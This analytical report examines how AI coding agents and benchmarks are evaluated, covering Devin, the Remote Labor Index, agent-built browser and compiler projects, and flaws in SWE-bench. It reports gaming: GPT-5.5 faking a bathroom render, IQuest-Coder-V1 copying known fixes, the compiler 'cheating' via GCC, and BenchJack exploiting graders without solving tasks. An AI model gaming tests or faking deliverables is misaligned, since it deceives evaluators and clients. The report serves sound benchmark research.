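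A Stanford researcher who used Devin for a month notes in *Hands-on Experience with Devin* that the best scores on a smaller version of SWE-bench had risen from 0.33% to 55% in little more than a year, but users were still disappointed. The researcher attributes many of Devin's failures to poor communication and a poor grasp of the situation, which a benchmark with a fixed task description doesn't test. This explanation is plausible and fits the Upwork job, where information about what the client wanted was missing. However, the researcher builds agents that collaborate with people and so has some stake in it.

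### Testing agents on freelance projects

To test the freelance claim fairly, a tester would have to choose jobs without regard to what the agent does well, give it the client's whole request, have a person judge the finished work as a client would, and report every attempt. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes fairly close. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly by paying experienced Upwork freelancers for samples of their past work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the freelancer's finished product. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 projects private to prevent contamination.

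Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. More reassuringly, the researchers also audited all the work that evaluators marked as successful.

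In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, which scored 2.5%. Evaluators found that 46% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 36% had missing parts, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. In one typical case, an agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The agents did best at sound editing, simple images, reports and code for interactive charts.

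Nine months later the rates were much higher, as Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard shows. These are some of its scores:

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | By July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | July 2026 | 8.3% |
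| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | July 2026 | 15.8% |

With 240 projects, the Wilson interval is about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus, so chance can't explain the improvement. But the test setup had changed as well as the models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent in the July tests had a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. The budget per project rose from $30 in the original tests to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which isn't far below the median price of a human freelancer. Without results for an older model in the new setup, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the models.

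According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 of the 240 projects. Its score on those was 16.1%, and it would have been 14.6% overall if the model had failed the remaining 22. The current score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240, which suggests that the testers have since completed the set. Fable 5 is well ahead of the other models on any of these figures.

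The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI agent that opened the files and judged them as a client might. Even after the researchers calibrated it on older models, the agent gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while the human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator would have to open the 3D model to notice that it was crude and misshapen. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

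The RLI is only a partial test of what Cognition claimed. Devin is not on the leaderboard, and much of the benchmark is design, video, audio and architecture work. The researchers excluded back-end programming, the part of software that runs on servers, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform. They also left out jobs that require talking to the client, which Internet of Bugs considers the hardest part of a developer's work. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the RLI and similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

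A later test, like Answer.AI's, used a company's everyday work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch AI's researchers graded the work against a list of requirements, so the score isn't the share of tasks that the models finished. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give "not yet" as the short answer to whether AI could automate the group's work. One of Epoch AI's researchers had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and the attempt failed on every one.

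### Devin in late 2026

The Devin of 2026 is very different from the one Answer.AI tested. It combines Cognition's own models with newer ones from other companies. In November Cognition added Devin Bots, which divide up a large project, assign the parts to several Devin agents and supervise them for days or weeks.

Cognition's own models have improved quickly too. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.1% for its predecessor and 47.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. On another benchmark, SWE Marathon, it scored 54.9%, up from 32.5%, while Opus 5.5 scored 73.1%. These scores are for the model rather than for Devin, which can use a stronger model when a task needs one.

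Companies now use Devin on a large scale. Cognition (2026) reported in December that its annual revenue, projected from current sales, had passed $1.4 billion, and that customers were accepting nearly twice as many of Devin's code changes each day as in September. An accepted change is better evidence than a demonstration because a customer decided to use the code. But Cognition doesn't say how many changes customers rejected, how large the accepted ones were, or how much people had to correct them, so readers can't work out Devin's success rate.

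The bank Citigroup is the most prominent example. Cognition writes that 14,000 engineers there have Devin and that it is "driving 30% savings" in spending on technology vendors. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) quotes Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, who told investors in October that Devin had made in-house development more efficient and that the bank had cut vendor spending by 30% by moving work in-house. Her statement supports the claim that Devin is useful to the bank, but it doesn't separate Devin's contribution from the effect of hiring fewer outside firms.

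The low success rates from 2024 and early 2025 are clearly out of date, but the current rate is hard to determine. Answer.AI's appendix describes all 20 tasks, so its team could rerun them on the current Devin and compare the results, but nobody seems to have published such a rerun.

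## A browser and a compiler written by teams of agents

Outsiders can't inspect most of the code Devin writes, because it belongs to Cognition's customers. In early 2026, however, two companies published whole programs that teams of agents had written. Cursor, then a start-up with a programming tool of the same name, had agents build a web browser, and Anthropic had agents build a compiler. People who tried the programs soon found serious faults in both. Cursor had announced its browser with little more than a line count and a short video, while Anthropic had published test results and a list of defects.

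### Cursor's announcement

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post of 14 January by the Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes how the company coordinated hundreds of agents running mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Planner agents divided the work into tasks, which worker agents carried out. Cursor tested the system by giving it the goal of "building a web browser from scratch". The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

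Lin linked to the code, showed the browser on screen, and said that building a browser is extremely difficult. He concluded that hundreds of agents could make "real progress on ambitious projects", but he never wrote that the browser worked.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further on X. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wrote, in a post with over 6 million views, that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. He also mentioned a custom engine for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The claim that the browser "kind of works" is modest, but anyone can test it by starting the browser.

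### The build that failed

The agents wrote the browser in the programming language Rust. A compiler has to translate Rust source code into instructions for the processor before the program can run. If the code contains certain errors, the compiler stops without producing a program.

On 16 January the programmer embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors, as described in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). embedding-shapes then went back through the last 100 commits, or saved changes to the code, and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly. Recent changes had gone into the main version while the project's automated tests, which check the code after each change, were failing. Cursor had not provided build instructions or named a version that worked. embedding-shapes thought that anyone who claims to have built a browser should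 at least show that it compiles and can display a trivial page.

Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI, disagreed with part of this. He wrote in a Hacker News thread that the agents had been compiling the browser all along, and that people had misread the failing tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because embedding-shapes had run the compiler and quoted its error message. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, also acknowledged "some build errors".

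Lin's follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, helps reconcile the two accounts. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor therefore let agents leave errors for others to repair. The code was "perhaps rarely completely clean", but the number of errors stayed small.

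The agents made nearly 30,000 commits in total, and about 1,000 an hour at their peak, so 100 commits may represent only six minutes of work. The check proved that the version Cursor had published didn't compile, but it is much weaker evidence for embedding-shapes' suspicion that the browser had never compiled. Still, Cursor needed only one version that compiled for its release. Lin now suggests that such a system needs a final pass to fix errors before a release.

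### The browser that ran

One outsider got the browser running after two hours of fixing compile errors and bugs. The Hacker News critic embedding-shape objected that this was not the "autonomous coding" Cursor had claimed. Some pages reportedly took a minute to load.

Within days Cursor had repaired the code and added instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes following them on 19 January and getting a working browser. Google's home page looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign. His own blog was legible, but a quotation mark was repeated in the wrong places. He called the results "very impressive" and wrote that he had not expected a browser of this quality until 2029.

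Lin told Willison in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), that Cursor had never intended the browser to be usable. Cursor wanted to study how large numbers of agents work together, and a browser suited this because detailed specifications exist and anyone can see the progress. At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once. In Lin's demonstration, pages from Wikipedia and CNN appeared slowly but were usable. JavaScript was off because the agents had decided to disable the unfinished engine.

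Willison's test therefore supports "kind of works", at least for the repaired version. It doesn't show that the agents got the browser working without help. Several accounts contributed to the repairs, and nobody gave a clear answer when someone asked on Hacker News whether an agent or a person had made them. Cursor's agents ran for a week without anyone steering them, but Lin had changed their instructions between runs as he learned what went wrong.

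"From scratch" was also an exaggeration. The agents used Taffy, an existing code library, to arrange the elements of a page, and one of them added an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, to avoid waiting for other agents to finish a custom one. Lin explained that the custom engine had itself started as a copy of one of his personal projects. He told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. For a later run, he gave the agents a list of forbidden libraries, which he says corrected the problem.

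The agents did write much of the browser, though. Willison took the obvious display errors as a sign that they had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. Gregory Terzian, a browser engineer, agreed in a reply to wilsonzlin that the code was neither copied nor just a set of connected libraries, but he called it "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser engine. Terzian was not entirely disinterested, since he offered to help Cursor do it properly. But Lin also writes that the first simple version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser.

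### A million lines and a screenshot

Reports differ on the program's length. Lin gave over a million lines, Willison (2026) about 1.6 million, and Cursor's Jordan Topoleski told R&D World that the agents had produced 1.3 million in six days. The project kept growing, which may explain the differences.

The line count matters little, because it measures how much the agents wrote, not what the program can do. After criticising Cursor, embedding-shapes built a browser using a single agent under close direction. It took three days and 20,000 lines, about an eightieth of the length Willison gives for Cursor's. It used no Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system for text and images. It displayed Willison's blog well, with one picture missing. A million lines were clearly not necessary for the results in the screenshots, although this doesn't prove that the smaller browser could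 do everything Cursor's could.

Agents can also make a program longer by writing the same code twice. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, noticed this so often while building his compiler that he assigned one agent to merge duplicate code.

A screenshot shows that some version of the program displayed one page at least once. A viewer can't tell from it how long the page took to load, how many other pages failed, or which parts came from a library. The published code was much more informative. An outsider discovered within two days that the program didn't compile, and anyone could repeat the test.

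### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026 Carlini described a similar project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

According to Carlini, the compiler can build a version of the Linux operating system that starts up on three families of processors. It can also compile the game Doom and large programs such as the database SQLite. It passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites he tried it on, including one developed for GCC, the standard free compiler.

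He also lists what it can't do:

- A small part of Linux that runs when an x86 computer starts must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60, so it calls GCC for this part. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats here".
- A compiler's output has to go through an assembler, which turns it into machine code, and a linker, which joins the pieces into one program. The agents' versions of both were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's.
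- It doesn't compile every project.
- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
- The Rust code is reasonable but far below an expert's standard.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

The compiler was "from scratch" in a stricter sense than the browser. It relies only on Rust's standard library, and the agents had no internet access. But they did use an existing compiler, GCC, to find bugs. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini had them compile most of the files with GCC and only a random selection with their own compiler. If Linux then failed, the problem was in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. The model had also learned from existing compilers in training.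 Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, argues in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust. He doesn't consider this a fault, since he learned from GCC himself.

### What outsiders found

The first bug report came within hours. The project's instructions included an example program that prints "Hello world". It didn't compile on new installations of two common Linux systems because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong place. The mistake was small, but thousands of tests on a properly configured machine would not reveal it.

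*CCC vs GCC* (2026), published on 8 February, reports a more thorough test. The compiler translated all 2,844 C files in the chosen Linux configuration without an error, but linking then failed with 40,784 errors, so there was no finished system to start. This result and Carlini's may both be right despite seeming to conflict, because his demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, while this test apparently left more of the work to the agents' own tools. Even so, someone who read only that the compiler "can build Linux" would have been misled about what happens when they try it.

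SQLite compiled and gave correct answers, but it ran very slowly. A set of database operations that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC took over two hours, 737 times as long. The ratio is misleading because one query accounts for about 98% of the two hours. The other operations together took roughly ten times as long as with GCC.

*CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to about a billion steps, each about four times slower because of CCC's inefficient code, with further delays from the larger program. But if each step takes four times as long, so does the whole query, no matter how many steps there are. GCC's version finished in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion steps, so it must have used a shortcut that CCC's version missed. Perhaps CCC mistranslated the part of SQLite that plans queries, in which case SQLite could still return correct answers.

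Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' joke with real measurements, gives a better idea of how fast the compiled programs ordinarily run. Across eight standard benchmark programs, performance was on average more than 70% lower than with GCC. One of the eight crashed every time on an Arm processor. The compiler also accepted a faulty program that GCC rejects.

### Tests the agents had not seen

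A conformance suite is a fixed set of tests that check whether a program follows a standard. It is better evidence than a screenshot because it has many cases, each with a known right answer, and people other than the developer usually chose them. Browser makers share a suite called Web Platform Tests, but Lin's announcement didn't include a score on it.

Agents can also use a suite as a guide, fixing one failed test after another. Willison calls conformance suites "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI. But a high score is less impressive when the agents have worked on those same tests until they passed. Lattner considered the compiler real progress and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation". But he saw signs that the agents had aimed at passing the tests, and he expected the compiler to do badly outside them.

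One way to check this is to generate new tests. John Regehr's research group develops Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that write random C programs. YARPGen can predict what its programs should print. With Csmith, the tester compiles each program with two compilers and compares what the resulting programs print, a method called differential testing. If the results differ, at least one compiler has a bug. The worst kind of bug is a miscompilation, in which the compiler reports no error but produces a program that does the wrong thing.

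Someone had already tried both tools on Anthropic's compiler and found many miscompilations. Regehr (2026) continued the search with YARPGen. He cut each failing program down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so that Codex could fix the bug in the compiler. After 11 fixes, he ran each tool overnight.

| Compiler | Csmith programs miscompiled | YARPGen programs miscompiled |
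|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic published it | 14 of 101 | 5 of 101 |
| After 11 fixes | 0 of about 200,000 | 0 of about 200,000 |

The first row shows how much a fixed test suite can miss. A compiler that passed 99% of the tests in most suites produced wrong code for about one in seven of Csmith's programs. The bugs were basic. In C, for example, converting −8 to the usual unsigned type gives 4,294,967,288 (2³² − 8), because unsigned numbers can't be negative. The compiler sometimes treated the result as −8. Regehr writes that such bugs don't occur in serious compilers.

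The result in the second row is surprisingly good. If a compiler gets a share p of programs wrong, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. With 200,000 tests, the remaining error rate on programs like these is therefore probably below 1 in 60,000. Regehr points out that the compiler could easily have been so specialised for its original tests that no reasonable number of fixes would help. It needed only 11, which suggests Lattner was too pessimistic, at least about the parts of C that these tools cover.

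The tools use only a subset of C, and Regehr expects more bugs outside it. They don't measure speed or check whether the compiler rejects faulty programs. They also don't show whether maintainers would accept the code, a limitation shared by coding benchmarks. Regehr finds the compiler impressive at some level, but doesn't consider it even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers.

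New tests also lose some of their value once the agents have used them. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another agent-built C compiler, which its developers tested on 100 Csmith programs. At first 61 passed, 6 were miscompiled, and 29 failed to compile because of one type of error. Repairs fixed all six miscompilations and 26 of the 29 compilation failures without breaking any of the 61, so at least 93 now pass. But these are the same 100 programs that revealed the bugs. Regehr's overnight runs are stronger evidence because they used new programs after the repairs.

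### A million lines with a finished program to compare

The new version of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, is the largest agent-written program from later in 2026 with a comparable record. Bun's co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had Claude translate it from Zig into Rust. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote a million lines of code in less than two weeks, and that all of Bun's existing tests passed before the new code replaced the old.

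The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner first tried the process on three of the 1,448 files and had separate Claude sessions criticise the results, then divided the remaining files among 64 agents. He supervised the work much more closely than Lin had. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output for bugs and having Claude change the process when something went wrong.

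This was easier to check than Cursor's browser. The old version of Bun already did what the new one should do, and its test suite contained a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Even so, 19 things that had worked in the old version broke after the switch. Anthropic says it has fixed them all, and it has included the Rust version in Claude Code since June. The new Bun is therefore in everyday use, which Cursor never attempted with its browser, but it seems nobody independent has tested it as thoroughly as Regehr tested the compiler.

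## SWE-bench: what a coding score shows

The developers of Bun and of the C compiler relied on test suites to show that their programs worked. SWE-bench uses the same kind of test, on a smaller scale, to decide whether an AI agent has fixed a bug. From 2024, AI companies routinely reported scores on one version, SWE-bench Verified, when they released new models. OpenAI, which had helped create that version, abandoned it in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. That score doesn't mean that an agent could solve 80.9% of real software problems, or even that it had correctly solved 80.9% of the tasks.

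### From a bug report to a score

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users can also open issues to report bugs or request features. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which contains a proposed change to the code (a patch). A maintainer of the project decides whether to merge it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that met four conditions:

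- A maintainer had merged the pull request.
- It resolved an issue.
- It changed the project's tests, which suggests that the programmer had added a test for the bug.
- At least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

They also dropped tasks that caused errors during installation or when the code ran. That left 2,294 tasks.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after it, so they check whether the agent has broken something else. The agent solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

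In one task, a user reported that a function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashed when given (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test calls the function with that expression and checks the result. This is a fair test, because any fix that produces the correct result will pass.

Many other tests are less fair. The programmers who wrote them already knew the fix and wanted to check that it worked. They had no reason to make sure the tests would accept every other correct fix and reject every wrong one.

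### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the library ignored an option called "copy". To pass, an agent had to make the library issue a warning in the exact words the developers agreed on in a later discussion. An agent that had seen only the user's report had practically no chance of passing.

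OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3%, and chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, in the best available harness, scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had understated what agents could do.

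The review was less suited to finding tests that were too easy to pass. The developers rated every task on whether its tests were too strict, but they could report overly easy tests only in a free-text comment.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the remaining tasks. An experienced engineer who knows the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three would take more than four hours. Nearly half of all the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. So even with a flawless grader, a perfect score would show only that an agent can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects.

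The harness affects SWE-bench scores too. DeepSeek reported a score of 57.6% for its R1-0528 model in one harness, but Brand and Denain measured 33% in another. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, notes that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the harness, test environment and token limits. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### The tasks that models kept failing

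By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks to be flawed (the numbers of tasks follow from OpenAI's percentages):

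| Main problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task came from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task's tests use a function called `get_annotation`, which the programmer created as part of the original fix. The issue doesn't mention this name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three bugs. The agent reads about only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

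OpenAI chose tasks that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of tasks were invalid, after finding 14 invalid ones among 40 that none of the top five systems had solved. OpenAI's audit had more reviewers and covered more tasks, so I expect its figure to be more accurate, but reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much an agent should be able to guess.

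If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks by programming skill alone, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models were already close to this. A score well above 83.6% might reflect a model's memory more than its programming skill.

### Fixes that models remember

GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a new `edit_only` option, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added such an option around version 4.1 and that it would include one.

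OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, using up to 15 turns for each. In some cases, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of the description and the fix.

These examples prove that the models were trained on some of the tasks, but not how much this raised the scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model memorized, and a model may be able to fix a bug without memorizing the answer.

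In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect. To find out whether a project had been in a model's training data, they gave the model the beginnings of unusual passages from the project's code and counted how often it completed them exactly. They also checked whether the human fix was still in the project's code when the training data ended. If both were true, they treated the task as contaminated and removed it.

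On tasks that take a person one to four hours, this lowered the scores of the top ten entries by more than 20% of their original value. That group has only about 40 tasks, so a few results can change the figure a lot. The tasks that remained may also have been harder for other reasons. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025.

OpenAI, by contrast, writes that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed" to it in training. Both findings may be right. A strong model can fix most of the bugs without remembering anything, which would explain the small overall effect in 2025. But some of the flawed tasks require details that nobody could work out from the issue, so memory could still account for much of the progress at the highest scores.

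### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that companies switch to Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro (Deng and Da, 2025). Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, and some would take a professional hours or days. Scale AI keeps many of the tasks private, and OpenAI follows scores on the 731 public ones. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but no model could reproduce a complete fix.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review of these tasks, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review, five experienced engineers checked each task, and they found 249 broken, or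 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

Some problems, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that leave out requirements, had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified. Other descriptions pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found thin tests, which let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers considered thin tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review put the share at 4.1%.

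At least part of the rise in scores was real. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks. Even if the best model passed all 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken, it must also have passed at least 338 of the other 482, or 70%. The earlier model passed about 170 tasks, so it passed at most 35% of those 482. If the engineers found all the broken tasks, the success rate on the sound ones therefore at least roughly doubled.

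The same numbers show that models often pass broken tasks. The sound tasks and those with thin tests total about 551, so the best model must have passed at least 36 tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made success difficult. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered it from training, or the tasks may have been less broken than the engineers thought.

### Errors in both directions

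Overly strict tests and incomplete task descriptions make agents look weaker than they are, while contamination and tests that check too little make them look stronger. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly found overly strict tests because it covered tasks that models failed. Finding tests that check too little requires examining the tasks that models passed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, rechecked patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They used language models to write additional tests, first for lines of code that the original tests never ran. They then had a model invent plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch those. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

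In Yu and colleagues' main example, an agent had to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The password must be text, so the human fix converts it to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test only used a password that was already text. The new test uses a number. Leaving out the conversion is a real bug, but a minor one, and the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords. By OpenAI's standard, the new test might check for something the description leaves out. Yu and colleagues did try to loosen tests that were too specific, but some of the 2,184 rejections are probably debatable.

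Other estimates vary widely. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites another study in which 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the human fix. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so 29.6% is probably too high an estimate of the share of accepted patches that were wrong.

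It is tempting to hope that the errors in the two directions cancel out, but in general they don't. Suppose an agent correctly solves a share a of the tasks, the tests reject a share r of correct solutions, and they accept a share w of wrong ones. Then

score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

If r and w are both 10%, an agent that really solves 20% of the tasks scores 26%, and one that really solves 80% scores 74%. The benchmark overrates the weak agent and underrates the strong one, and a true difference of 60 points shrinks to 48. (The 10% is only for illustration. In practice r and w differ between agents, which can also change their ranking.)

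### Whether maintainers would merge the code

A project can reject a patch even if it passes good tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches that had passed the automatic grader, and decided whether they would merge them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

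Reviewers differ in how strict they are, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which patches were human. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, which METR treats as the highest rate an agent could be expected to reach. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

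After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's score, compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that the models passed the grader on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty, but a substantial gap remains at either end of that range.

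Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. Other patches didn't fix the bug or broke something else, which the tests should have caught. GPT-5's code was clearly lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code. METR also estimated the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half the time, and got about 50 minutes using the grader's results and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has so few long tasks.

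METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the grader. OpenAI's audit suggests that this assumption is sometimes wrong. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, and only one issue had a valid patch among them, but METR hadn't chosen these patches at random. If the grader rejected many good patches, the real gap would be smaller.

METR does not claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments from a maintainer and revise the patch. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. It tested only one harness, and the maintainers couldn't use the automatic checks they normally rely on. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which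 helped the agents.

The study's newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for the models of late 2026. Still, the study shows that a grader's score and a maintainer's approval can differ widely.

### High scores without solving a task

In most of the wrong patches described so far, the agent was trying to fix the bug. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if an agent tries only to get points. They built BenchJack at the University of California, Berkeley, a system in which a coding agent searches a benchmark for weaknesses and then tries to exploit them. The agent could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

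BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. The nine include SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. BenchJack found 219 flaws in all. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and those affecting every task caused most of the harm. The most common serious flaw was too little separation between the agent's work and the grading.

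This doesn't mean the published scores are fake, because BenchJack was told to look for weaknesses, while a model in an ordinary test is told to do the task. But a model may find a shortcut anyway. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the known fixes.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. After one round, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks need a new design, because a small repair can't separate the grader from the agent's work.

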